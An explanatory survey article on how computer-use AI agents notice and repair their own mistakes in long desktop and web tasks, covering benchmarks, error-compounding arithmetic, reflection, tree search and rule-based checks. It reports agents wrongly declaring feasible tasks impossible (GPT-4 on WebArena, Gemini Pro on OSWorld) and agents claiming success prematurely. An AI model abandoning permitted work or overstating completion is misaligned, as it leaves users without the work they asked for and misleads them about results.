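# How computer-use agents notice and recover from their own mistakes in long tasks

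## What it takes to recover from a mistake on a screen

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in ordinary software by looking at screenshots and sending back clicks and keystrokes. Some agents can also type commands into a terminal. A run is one attempt at a task, from the starting state until the agent stops or uses up its steps. Runs have become longer. Tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of desktop agents, took about 30 actions each, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 on tasks in its successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026).

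Over hundreds of actions, an agent will get something wrong, and whether it finishes the task then depends on what it does next. This section covers the agent's own mistakes, not crashes or faults that researchers plant on purpose. Research papers call these mistakes "policy-induced errors" (the policy is whatever rule the model follows to choose actions).

### The loop, and what it leaves out of view

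An agent works in a cycle, described in OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*. A program sends the task to the model, which returns one or more actions. The program carries them out and sends back a new screenshot, and the model chooses again. The cycle ends when the model returns no more actions. Before acting, the model usually writes out some reasoning, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* describes as a running monologue over present and past screenshots and actions.

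An agent without a terminal learns what a click did almost entirely from the next screenshot. In *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for Claude, the program can respond to a click with just "OK", which confirms that the mouse clicked but not that it clicked the right button. Models also send actions in batches, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, so a missed click can spoil the typing before the model sees the result of either. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. The guide suggests instructing Claude to look at a screenshot after every step, state whether the step succeeded, and try again if it did not.

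Screenshots use many tokens, the units in which a model reads its input. Anthropic puts each screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so 318 of them would use about 320,000 to 570,000. Developers therefore delete old ones. By default, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and clearing the rest every 25 turns. For its newest models, it advises against this because deleting a screenshot also invalidates the reasoning the model wrote after it. It recommends smaller screenshots and a condensed history instead. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of recovery in long desktop tasks, gave agents the 20 most recent screenshots.

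Even a full set of screenshots would be an incomplete record. Hu and colleagues define the state of the machine after each step as everything that persists on it, namely files, application databases and the interface. An action can change any part of that state, but a screenshot shows only some of it. A cell on another tab, a draft saved by a website or an item in a shopping basket can be wrong while the visible window looks fine.

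### A wrong year in an order

Suppose a user asks an agent to order as many toner cartridges as the office used in 2025, enter the cost in the budget spreadsheet, and email the supplier's confirmation to the accounts department. The usage figures are in a workbook with one tab per year. At step 12 the agent opens the 2024 tab instead of the 2025 tab, so it reads 40 instead of 60 and continues with the wrong number.

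If the agent had clicked a few pixels to the side of the tab, the next screenshot would have shown the same sheet as before. Such mistakes are visible at once, though an agent may still fail to act on what it sees. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, typed a post while the text box was not active. The text went into the browser's search bar and the box stayed empty. The agent then typed the text again in the same way.

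Opening the wrong tab produces no such sign. The order form accepts 40 as readily as 60, the price is correct for 40 cartridges, and the budget adds up. This is a hidden error, one whose effects don't appear as a fault on the screen until some steps later, if at all. The tab's "2024" label was visible at step 12, but the agent would have had to compare it with its instructions to notice the mistake. Hu and colleagues report a similar real case, in which a task called for the wage from the most recent filed tax return. The agent EvoCUA-32B reached a page listing the 2024 and 2023 returns, opened 2023, and never got back to the right one.

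Many of the errors that make long runs fail are hidden at first. In 619 failed runs that human annotators reviewed for Hu and colleagues, 78.1% of the errors surfaced three or more steps after the action that caused them. The median delay was 17 steps. In 60% of the cases where the error surfaced at all, the first clear evidence came at the last step. Because the study covers only failed runs, it leaves out mistakes that an agent caught and fixed in time. Quickly visible mistakes are presumably easier to catch, so the hidden share of all mistakes is probably smaller than 78%.

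### Noticing, finding the cause, repairing

Suppose that at step 45 the budget spreadsheet shows last year's usage, 60, beside the new order for 40. An agent now needs three abilities to recover, and it can have one without the others.

The agent has to notice that the two numbers conflict. Then it has to find the cause, which could be a typing slip in the order form, a misread digit, a wrong tab, or a good reason for ordering less. It is looking for what Hu and colleagues call the root-cause step, the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which the task could still have succeeded. Here that is step 12, 33 steps back. With a limit of 20 screenshots, the agent no longer has the one showing the 2024 tab, so it must either reason backwards from the consequences or open the workbook again. As an error spreads, it leaves more traces and becomes easier to notice, but its origin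 drops out of the agent's record.

Finally, the agent has to correct everything the wrong value affected. If it changes the order to 60 but leaves the old cost in the budget, the budget will still be wrong.

Undoing a mistake means returning the software to its state before the mistake, for example by pressing Ctrl+Z or restoring a saved copy. Backtracking is the broader practice of going back to an earlier point in the task to try another route. It works properly only if the agent also restores the state, including the parts that the screen does not show. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) defines this strictly, counting a recovered state as a match for its target only if the same later actions would lead to the same results. The toner order shows why it isn't enough for the two states to look the same. The agent goes back to the product page, sees an empty quantity box, types 60 and adds the cartridges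 to the basket. If the basket still holds the first 40, the order is now for 100.

Correcting while going forward means fixing the current state without undoing earlier steps. The agent overwrites 40 with 60 wherever it appears or, if the order has already gone through, places a second one for 20. This often takes the least effort, but it requires knowing exactly what the error affected. Starting again requires the least diagnosis but takes the most steps. It also doesn't remove the effects of the first try unless the machine can be reset to a stored snapshot, as a researcher can do with a test machine. On somebody's real computer, the agent may start again with a draft order still in the basket and a wrong line still in the budget.

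An action is irreversible when the agent can no longer restore the earlier condition, usually because the effect has left the machine (an email, a payment) or because no copy survives (a permanent deletion). The same click may be reversible in one program and irreversible in another. An action can also become irreversible over time, as when a supplier allows cancellation for only an hour. A follow-up action can limit the damage. For example, a second email can retract the first, although the recipient will still have read it. In another case from Hu and colleagues, a document listed ten award categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies.

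OpenAI tells developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before it deletes data, sends or submits anything to a third party, or confirms a financial transaction. This is a limited safeguard against hidden errors, because a prompt to approve 40 cartridges helps only if the user remembers that the number should be 60.

### Why repair matters more as tasks get longer

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented the best-known argument that long outputs must fail. He gave it in his opening statement at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* The argument concerns language models that write one token after another. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially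 as *n* grows. In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can lower *e* but cannot remove the problem. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The argument also applies to agents if each step is an action and *p* is the chance that an action is a mistake. With *p* at 1%, an agent would complete 74% of 30-step tasks, like those in the older tests, but only 4% of 318-step tasks, like those in the newer ones.

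The calculation makes the strong assumption that no mistake is ever repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in the systems people run. He proposes testing the formula against a model in which errors are recoverable. The simplest version adds one quantity, the share *r* of its mistakes that the agent repairs. A step then leaves an unrepaired mistake with probability *p*(1 − *r*), and the chance of success becomes (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

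| Share of mistakes repaired (*p* = 1%) | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% |
| 80% | 94% | 53% |
| 95% | 99% | 85% |

Repairing 80% of mistakes raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on short tasks, and from almost zero to about half on long ones. In this formula, success depends on *p* and *r* only through the product *p*(1 − *r*), so repairing 80% of mistakes has the same effect as making one-fifth as many.

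An agent is arguably better placed here than the text generator LeCun had in mind, because it sees new evidence after every action. But that evidence mostly reveals visible mistakes, and a single *r* doesn't distinguish these from hidden ones. If 78.1% of mistakes surface more than two steps later, as in the failed runs, an agent that repairs every mistake that surfaces within two steps but no others has an *r* of about 22%. Its success rate over 318 steps rises from 4% to only 8%. Failed runs overstate the share of hidden mistakes, so such an agent would actually do better than this. Still, checking the last click can't replace going back over earlier work.

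The formula's assumption that errors are independent also fails. One mistake makes others more likely because later steps build on its result, and an agent facing the same screen tends to repeat itself, as Qwen did with the inactive text box. But mistakes also cluster in hard tasks, which makes the formula too pessimistic about the average. If half of all tasks carried no risk and the other half carried a 2% risk per step, the mean risk per step would still be 1%, yet the agent would complete about 50% of 318-step tasks even if it never repaired anything. LeCun made the assumption explicit in later slides. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a September 2025 version with the words "assuming independence of errors".

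Repairs also add steps, and the agent can make a new mistake on each one. At *p* = 1% and *r* = 80%, an agent makes about two and a half repairs in 318 steps. If each repair meant redoing 17 steps, the median delay that Hu and colleagues found, the run would grow by about 43 steps and the chance of success would fall from 53% to about 49%. That loss is modest unless the run has a fixed step limit, in which case the agent may run out of steps partway through a repair.

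### Measuring recovery

*r* is hard to observe because most tests record only whether the task was completed. A takeover test tries to isolate recovery. Researchers take a failed run, find the step that caused the failure, and replay the recorded actions on a fresh copy of the machine up to and including the mistake. They then hand control to an agent, giving it the task and the recorded history as if it were its own, without warning it about the mistake. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built such a test from failed runs on OSWorld, and Hu and colleagues built one for longer workflows. In both, human experts first corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes so that the agent would inherit only one.

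Takeover depth is the number of steps between the root-cause step and the handover. Bu and colleagues tested depths from 0 to 5. Hu and colleagues went up to 25, which is enough steps for the original screenshot to drop out of the agent's history. In the toner example, a takeover at depth 5 would begin at step 17, after the agent had read the wrong number but perhaps before it had used it.

The test gives two measures. The post-error success rate is the share of takeovers in which the agent completes the task. The error-awareness rate is the share in which the agent says that something earlier went wrong. Bu and colleagues looked for such a statement immediately after the handover. Under Hu and colleagues' scoring instructions, it can appear anywhere in the agent's later reasoning and need not name the exact error, so the two sets of error-awareness figures are not directly comparable. Both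 depend on what the agent writes down, so an agent that wrote little could fix a mistake and still count as unaware.

The post-error success rate is likely to underestimate *r*, the share of everyday mistakes that agents correct, for two reasons. Takeover tests draw on failed runs, so the mistakes in them are ones that an agent had already missed or could not repair. The agent must also finish the rest of the task without a new fatal error.

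Results also depend on how many runs an agent gets and how many must succeed. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of three runs, and All-Pass@4 is the share that it completes in all four runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run of every task would score about 88% on Pass@3 and 6% on All-Pass@4. A single lucky recovery can be enough for a task to count toward Pass@3, so All-Pass@4 is a better measure of reliability.

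The most familiar measure is first-attempt success, the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single run from the normal starting state. A successful run can include mistakes that the agent corrected. A run in which the agent opened the 2024 tab, saw the discrepancy at step 45 and corrected the order and the budget counts the same as one in which it opened the right tab to begin with. In the formula above, an agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors has a first-attempt success rate of 53% over 318 steps, the same as an agent that errs on 0.2% and repairs none. A rising score could therefore come from better recovery, fewer mistakes, or both.

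## The agents of 2023 and 2024 and the first attempts to make them check their work

### What the first tests found

Early agents failed most of the tasks researchers gave them. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks in working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's back office. A program checked each result, for instance by looking up whether a post had reached the right forum. The agents read each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons, links and fields, and could take up to 30 steps per task. The best agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks.

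GPT-4 often gave up too soon. WebArena deliberately includes some impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the prompt told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible. Given this instruction, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. When Zhou and colleagues removed the instruction, success on feasible tasks rose from 8.63% to 13.02%, but the share of impossible tasks that GPT-4 recognised fell from 77.78% to 44.44%. Much of the quitting therefore came from the prompt's wording. The trade-off still matters for recovery, because an agent at a dead end has to decide whether its route is wrong or the task is impossible.

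The agent also repeated itself. In one run it typed "DMV area" into a search box and kept retyping it until it ran out of steps, even though the page outline showed the text was already there. Other mistakes left no visible error on the page. Asked for the best-selling product of 2022, GPT-4 took the name from a homepage list of recent best-sellers instead of generating the sales report. Zhou and colleagues suspected that training on dialogues was the cause, because small differences in wording rarely matter in conversation and a model may learn to overlook them.

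*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) moved the test to a full desktop, with 369 tasks in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. Computer science students who were new to the software completed 72.36% of the tasks. The best agent, GPT-4 reading an accessibility tree, completed 12.24%, and no agent working from screenshots alone completed more than 5.80%.

In a sample of 550 failures, more than 75% included a click in the wrong place. Some agents misclicked, adjusted and misclicked again until they ran out of steps. Others accidentally opened a pop-up or an unrelated program and could not get back to the task. The next screenshot usually shows that a click was misplaced, so these agents failed to correct their mistakes as well as to click accurately. However, they had little chance to recover, because they had only 15 steps and saw only the three most recent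 observations and actions. Some models also quit early. Gemini Pro, working from screenshots, tended to declare tasks infeasible, which earned it credit on the 30 tasks that were infeasible.

Developers have long since replaced these models, and *OSWORLD 2.0* has succeeded OSWorld. *WebATLAS* (2025) uses a quality-controlled subset of 165 WebArena tasks instead of the full set, arguing that many of the original tasks are impossible. It cites the human score of 78% as evidence, but this is weak support because Zhou and colleagues traced half of the human failures to misread instructions and incomplete work.

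### Criticism before the click

Researchers had proposed remedies even before WebArena appeared. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) had a model criticise its own output and then improve it. The model first writes a plan, then looks for problems with it in response to a second prompt, and writes a better plan in response to a third. For each step, the model proposes an action and rewrites it to fit the current page, so that "click the email from Bob" becomes a click on a particular heading. It then rewrites the action, up to three times, until the program can execute it.

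All of this happens before the agent acts. It can lower *p*, the chance that an action is a mistake, but it does little to raise *r*, the share of mistakes the agent repairs afterwards.

On 55 tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small practice web pages, the agent beat earlier ones that had learned only from demonstrations or only from reinforcement learning. It needed two or three demonstrations per task in its prompt. It is unclear how much the criticism contributed, because Kim and colleagues tested the planning stage by removing the whole plan, not just the criticism of it. Removing the final rewrite into executable form cut success on the simpler tasks by 60%, but that step is closer to correcting syntax than to reconsidering a decision.

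In the same paper, self-criticism raised scores on all eight test sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions, for example from 77.95% to 85.43% on a set of school maths problems. But the procedure stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Without this check against the correct answer, the model found faults that weren't there, and its scores only matched those of plain prompting on half of the sets and fell below them on the rest.

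The central finding of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was that, without external feedback, models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. The result predates reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that leads a model to write out long reasoning before it acts, so it doesn't settle what current models can do.

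### Lessons for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) checks an agent's work after each attempt at a task. The evaluator that scores the attempt can be a fixed rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the record of it and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The program then resets the environment, and the agent tries again with at most the last three notes in its prompt.

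Shinn and colleagues tested reflection on AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks. A simple rule made the agent reflect and write notes if it had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of learning, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, while an agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

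One task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its note on the failure, the agent blamed the order of its search and concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first. This diagnosis was imprecise, since the agent had been standing beside the lamp with the mug in hand. But the note also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and it was enough for the agent to succeed on its second attempt, when it started the task over.

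The figure of 130 therefore measures success within about a dozen tries, each from a clean start. It is closer to Pass@3 with more runs than to a takeover test, where the agent must rescue a run already under way.

The method failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop that is much closer to computer use. Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. The notes it wrote were unhelpful, since a record that a search failed doesn't supply a better query. Shinn and colleagues point out that AlfWorld shows the agent which actions are available, whereas with a shop's search engine the agent has to come up with very different queries itself.

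Outside a test, an agent gets no signal that it has failed. Pan and colleagues (2024) had a separate model judge each run and passed its verdict to a Reflexion agent. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, list this system at 20.2% on WebArena, against 15.6% for GPT-4 with Reflexion. But a verdict on a finished run comes too late to prevent a mistake such as ordering the wrong number of toner cartridges. More recently, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps Reflexion's three-note memory but scores the agent after each action.

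### The screenshot as outside feedback

Huang and colleagues studied models that had only their own text to rely on. A computer-use agent gets a new screenshot after each action, so their finding doesn't apply to it directly, and how far it does apply depends on the mistake.

If the agent clicks a button and nothing changes, the screenshot is almost enough to show that the action failed. But if it opens the wrong year's tab, as in the toner order, the screenshot looks normal. With hidden errors like this, the agent is in nearly the same position as the models that Huang and colleagues studied.

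The agent also has to use the evidence it gets. In the "DMV area" run, the page outline showed the text in the box, but GPT-4 disregarded it. Shinn and colleagues tested the effects of evidence and interpretation separately on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single try. When it reflected on its code without running tests, it made harmful edits and the score fell to 52%. With tests but no written reflection, the score stayed at 60%. With both, it rose to 68%. These conditions were favourable, because a failed test shows an error far more explicitly than a screenshot does.

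Phone agents of 2024 tried to make checking the screenshot more explicit. *Mobile-Agent* (2024) instructed the model to try another action or adjust the last one if the screenshot had not changed after an action or showed a wrong page. The same model therefore had to notice problems while choosing its next step. *Mobile-Agent-v2* (2024) gave the checking to a separate reflection agent, which compares the screen before and after each action. If the action failed, it reports this to the decision agent, which chooses again. A separate model call made sense at the time because Xie and colleagues had found that models working from screenshots did not benefit from seeing more of the earlier ones.

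Mobile-Agent-v2 performed much better than its predecessor, but it also added a planning agent and a memory unit, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. Checking one action at a time would catch a click that missed the tab, but it could easily accept a click on the wrong tab, because that tab opened as the agent intended. *MobileUse* (2025) later used reflection at three levels, one of which looks back over recent steps for signs of progress.

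### Tree search with reset and replay

Koh and colleagues let an agent try several routes and return to an earlier point when one looked bad. Their program keeps a list of states that the agent could explore next, each with a score, and always takes the highest. One search works as follows:

1. The program takes the highest-scoring state from the list and brings the browser to it.
2. GPT-4o judges the state from the task, the actions so far and the recent screenshots. A success counts as 1, a failure that is on the right track as 0.5, and any other failure as 0. The program collects 20 judgements and averages them. Four successes, ten "on track" and six failures would give (4 + 5)/20 = 0.45.
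3. If this is the best score so far, the program records the state as the best one.
4. The search ends if the score passes a threshold or the program has examined 20 states. The agent then goes to the best state and continues from there.
5. Otherwise, unless the branch is already five states long, the program samples 20 suggestions for the next action and keeps the five most frequent. It carries out each one and adds the resulting states to the list. They keep their parent's score until their own turn comes, because judging them at once would mean more going back and forth.

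Returning to an earlier state is awkward because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed. The program therefore stores the actions that led to each state. To return to a state, it resets the environment to the start and replays those actions in order.

This restores the earlier state more faithfully than the back button does, but it works only if the reset also clears changes that aren't visible on the screen, such as items in a shopping basket. Fully resetting a WebArena site means restarting it from a stored image, which takes a few seconds to a minute according to Zhou and colleagues.

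Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a companion set of 910 tasks that involve images. Those agents could take at most five actions. GPT-4o reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena with 30 actions and no search, so exploring alternatives helped far more than extra steps did.

The benefit of search depended heavily on the judge. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent succeeded on 24.5% without search, 28.5% with a single judgement per state and 37.0% with the average of 20. With a judge that knew the true result, it succeeded on 43.5%. Better judging could therefore still help, and *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025) addressed this problem. But more than half of the tasks failed even with the perfect judge, so the agent often did not reach a successful state within the limits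 of the search.

Koh and colleagues estimate that the method needs up to 20 times as many model calls as running without search, and replaying actions adds more time. With five actions per task, the replays are short. At step 300 of a long task, returning 20 times in a single search would mean replaying about 6,000 actions. The judge also receives only the last five screenshots, which cover a whole run here but would miss the origin of many errors in a long task.

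The search also tests actions by carrying them out. Five trial clicks are harmless on a test site, but on a real one, any of them could place an order. Koh and colleagues suggest using a classifier to block hard-to-undo actions, or a model to simulate actions in advance. *WebATLAS* later used simulation.

### Anthropic's claim of October 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic claimed that its computer-use model would correct itself and retry when it met an obstacle. The model would then recover on its own, without a separate judge or search program.

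An OSWorld score could not establish this, because a run in which the agent repairs a mistake earns the same credit as a flawless one. The takeover tests by Bu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues did not appear until 2026. Evidence would also have to distinguish correcting a mistake from retrying, which is much easier. For example, the WebArena agent that kept typing "DMV area" retried each time without correcting its mistake.

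## Checkers and backtracking built around the model, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic expected its model to correct itself, but many research groups added separate checks around the model, usually by making further calls to a language model with a different prompt. The designs differ in what they compare, when the check runs and how far back the agent can go after a check finds a mistake.

### Comparing the expected change with the screen

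Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Agent-v3*, divide an agent's work into four roles. A Manager splits the task into subgoals, a Worker chooses the clicks and keystrokes, a Reflector checks each action, and a Notetaker saves information for later steps. They write the Reflector's job as a formula:

F = R(I, Sₜ, Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ)

I is the user's instruction, Sₜ and Sₜ₊₁ are the screenshots before and after step t, and Aₜ is the action. The action includes the command, the Worker's reasoning, and a short summary of the effect the Worker expects. The output F is a verdict of success or failure, with an explanation if the action failed.

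Suppose the Worker tries to submit a form but clicks just beside the button. It predicted that the next page would open, but the second screenshot still shows the form. The Reflector returns a failure with the explanation that the page did not change. The Manager can then revise the plan, and the Worker tries again with that explanation in its prompt. Ye and colleagues show a desktop run in which the Worker recovered from a failed click in this way, by repeating it.

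The Reflector mainly checks whether an action had the result the Worker expected. If the Worker in the toner example tries to open the 2025 tab but opens the 2024 tab, the Reflector can detect the mismatch. But if the Worker wrongly selects 2024 as the year it needs, the screen matches its expectation, and the Reflector could catch the mistake only by checking the user's instruction. The Notetaker runs after every success verdict, so it might then save the figure of 40 as a fact for all later steps.

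*ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the three-level reflection of *MobileUse* to check single steps, short runs of steps and the whole task. In one example, a search box needs two clicks before it accepts text, so an agent that has learned to click once and type can get stuck. An action reflector compares the screenshots before and after each step and should report that the first click did not activate the box. If it misses this, a trajectory reflector looks at the last three to five actions and may detect that the agent is making no progress. When the agent concludes that it has finished, a global reflector reviews the full list of actions and the latest screenshots, and can make the agent continue working.

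The middle level would still miss many hidden errors, because its window is five steps and Hu and colleagues found a median delay of 17. The global reflector covers the whole run, but mostly through the list of actions. It could catch the wrong tab if the list names the year, but probably not if the list only records a click.

### Rejecting an action and choosing another

In Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), *BacktrackAgent*, the agent does not move on until an action has passed two checks or it has used up its allowed corrections. Suppose a user orders a large coffee and the agent clicks "extra large":

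1. A generator proposes the click, and the program carries it out to get the resulting page.
2. A verifier applies two fixed rules. The action must be valid and correctly formatted, and the page must change unless the task is complete. The click passes, because the cup size on the page changed.
3. A judger, a model trained to give a yes-or-no verdict, compares the task, the action and the two pages. It should reject the click because the user asked for a large cup.
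4. A reflector receives the rejected action and the page it led to, and proposes another action. The checks then run again.

Wu and colleagues report results for each part on Mobile3M, a collection of pages recorded from 49 phone apps. Before correction, about 19.5% of the agent's actions were wrong. The checks flagged 43.58% of these errors, and the reflector corrected about 28% of those flagged. The repair rate, *r* in the earlier formula, was therefore about 12%, measured over single steps.

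The paper's own recovery figure, 38.93%, is higher, apparently because it includes correct actions that were wrongly flagged but that the reflector left unchanged. About a quarter of all flags were on correct actions, and the reflector replaced 28% of those actions with wrong ones. Per 100 steps, it fixed 2.4 mistakes and introduced 0.8. The agent also became slightly worse at typing. Wu and colleagues say this is because text entry changes the page very little and the reflector tended to replace correct search words with words from the task.

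These counts include as mistakes all actions that differ from the recorded answer, so some of the "wrong" actions may have been reasonable alternatives. Going back is also easy in this setting because Mobile3M stores its pages as a graph. The program can look up where an action leads and return to the previous page without undoing anything.

### Backing up several steps

Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *BEAP-Agent* that the last step before an agent recognises an error is often not the cause, so their agent can go back further. It treats a task as a depth-first search, following one route until it reaches a state with no untried actions, then returning to the nearest earlier state that still has one.

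On a real screen U(s) is almost never empty, because there is nearly always something else to click. A model therefore has to decide when a route is hopeless. Suppose the task is to change a privacy setting in Chrome and the agent clicks "Appearance" by mistake:

1. A Planner has written a list of subtasks. An Executor carries out the click and then explores two pages of fonts and themes.
2. After each action a Tracker updates the list and chooses among continuing, backtracking, giving up and declaring the task done. Here it eventually orders a backtrack.
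3. The Executor uses the history of the run to work out how to return, for instance by pressing the back button twice.
4. The Tracker judges from the new page whether the return succeeded. If it did not, the Executor tries again.
5. The program records the route through "Appearance" as a failure, and the Planner writes a new plan that avoids it.

BEAP-Agent backtracks with ordinary clicks and keystrokes, which takes much less work than the reset and replay of Koh and colleagues but leaves more room for error. On OSWorld, it backtracked in 35.8% of tasks and returned to a valid state in 65.5% of its attempts, taking 2.72 steps on average. The recovery rate was above 80% in Chrome, and Lu and colleagues suggest that large changes between pages make progress easier to follow. But these recovery rates are based on the Tracker's verdicts, so they depend on the same model judgement that the agent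 relies on, and that judgement covers only what the page shows.

### Evidence before the agent may stop

An agent can also fail by declaring success too early, for example after it flips a switch without checking that the setting changed. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents VLAA-GUI, which is built to prevent this. At the start, the agent turns the instruction into a list of conditions that will be visible on the screen. It can choose its own steps but has to show at the end that every condition holds.

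VLAA-GUI ends a run as a success only if two checks agree that the task is complete. The agent first checks its own list of completion conditions. If they are met, a separate model call checks the original instruction against the current screen and recent actions. It accepts only with visible evidence for each condition, including confirmation of any save, export or message. Otherwise it reports what is missing and the agent continues. For example, an agent exporting a document as a PDF might click "Cancel" instead of "Save" in the last window. The window closes either way, so an agent that ticks off planned steps may stop there, whereas VLAA-GUI's list might require the new file to appear in a folder.

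A second component, the Loop Breaker, runs after every action. If the same action produces no visible change twice, the agent must switch methods, for example from a menu to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen comes up three times, the agent must change its overall strategy. A model also reviews the recent steps for less obvious loops and can ban the repeated action.

The GPT-4 agent that kept typing "DMV area" would have hit the first limit almost immediately. The Loop Breaker would not help with a wrong number in an order form, because nothing there repeats. The completion check might catch that error if its conditions included the quantity and the agent had to show the 2025 tab as evidence. Han and colleagues acknowledge that when a condition concerns something the screen does not show, the agent has to use a visible stand-in, which may be inadequate.

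### How much the checks added

The fairest measure is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and rerun the test. Four of the comparisons below come from such ablations. Li and colleagues added ColorAgent's components one after another.

| Component | Test | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorAgent: three reflectors | AndroidWorld | 65.1% | 70.3% |
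| BacktrackAgent: verifier, judger and reflector | Mobile3M | 48.5% | 54.1% |
| BEAP-Agent: backtracking | OSWorld | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| VLAA-GUI: completion checks | OSWorld-Verified | 68.8% | 71.7% |
| VLAA-GUI: Loop Breaker | OSWorld-Verified | 71.6% | 71.7% |

The gains range from zero to nearly six points, and some amount to only a few tasks. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in phone apps, so ColorAgent's 5.2-point gain amounts to six tasks. BEAP-Agent's 1.9-point gain is about seven tasks out of 369, which could easily be due to chance, even though backtracking began in about 130 tasks. BacktrackAgent's result is more reliable because it covers 2,689 tasks and persisted when Wu and colleagues retrained the agent.

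When Lu and colleagues removed the whole Tracker, the score dropped more, to 23.6%. The Executor's model alone scored 24.0% in their test. Because the Tracker also keeps the plan up to date, this means a plan without updates was no better than no plan, and much of BEAP-Agent's improvement may come from tracking progress rather than backtracking.

In Wu and colleagues' ablation, nearly all of the gain came from the judger. Removing it lowered the score by 5.3 points, compared with 0.45 for removing the fixed rules. The rules catch clicks that do nothing, which a trained agent rarely makes.

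The figures for VLAA-GUI come from runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where removing the Loop Breaker made no practical difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, which was more prone to loops, the Loop Breaker nearly halved the wasted steps. When Han and colleagues tested additions to another agent, CoAct-1, the Loop Breaker added 0.9 points and the completion checks added 3.8. How much a check helps evidently depends on how often the model makes the mistake it catches.

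Ye and colleagues did not test Mobile-Agent-v3 without its Reflector, so the Reflector's contribution is unknown. Their 7-billion-parameter model on its own scored 66.4% on AndroidWorld. The full system scored 73.3%, but it used a 32-billion-parameter model and added planning, notes and web search. Li and colleagues list the larger model at 54.3% on its own, which would make the system's gain much bigger. However, they had corrected several faults in the test, so the two scores may not be comparable.

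Checking also slows the agent down: BacktrackAgent took 1.9 seconds per step on Mobile3M, compared with 1.0 second for the generator alone. Most of the extra time went to the judger, which examines every action, while the reflector runs only after a rejection.

### Rules in place of a second opinion

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, report a much worse result for checks written by a model. They gave a GPT-4o phone agent 25 long instructions, and it completed 10. They then reran the tasks with one of two reflection methods, one reviewing each action before the agent carried it out and the other reviewing it afterwards. Neither method helped the agent complete any of the 15 tasks it had failed. Their own system, VeriSafe Agent, helped it complete 9 of them, or 13 when VeriSafe Agent had a stored list of useful conditions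 from earlier tasks.

VeriSafe Agent uses a language model once, to translate the user's instruction into logical rules. For "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", the main rule is roughly this:

restaurant name = R and date = today and time < 19:00 and available = true → reserve

If the agent taps restaurant S by mistake, code inside the app intercepts the tap before it takes effect and reports what it would change, in this case the restaurant's name. The name does not satisfy the rule, so the agent gets a warning. It can go ahead anyway, because a correct sequence of steps can pass through states that look wrong. For example, a basket has to hold one apple before it can hold three. If the agent then tries to press "Reserve", the system checks the whole rule, blocks the tap without letting the agent override it, and lists the unmet conditions.

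VeriSafe Agent checks an irreversible action before it happens, without needing a model to predict what the action will do. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make such predictions, it raised false alarms on 60% of the correct runs in the harder set. Across 300 instructions, the better version of VeriSafe Agent had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% and missed 0.7% of the errors. The cost of its rules stays nearly constant as tasks get longer, whereas reflection at every step roughly doubled the agent's total cost.

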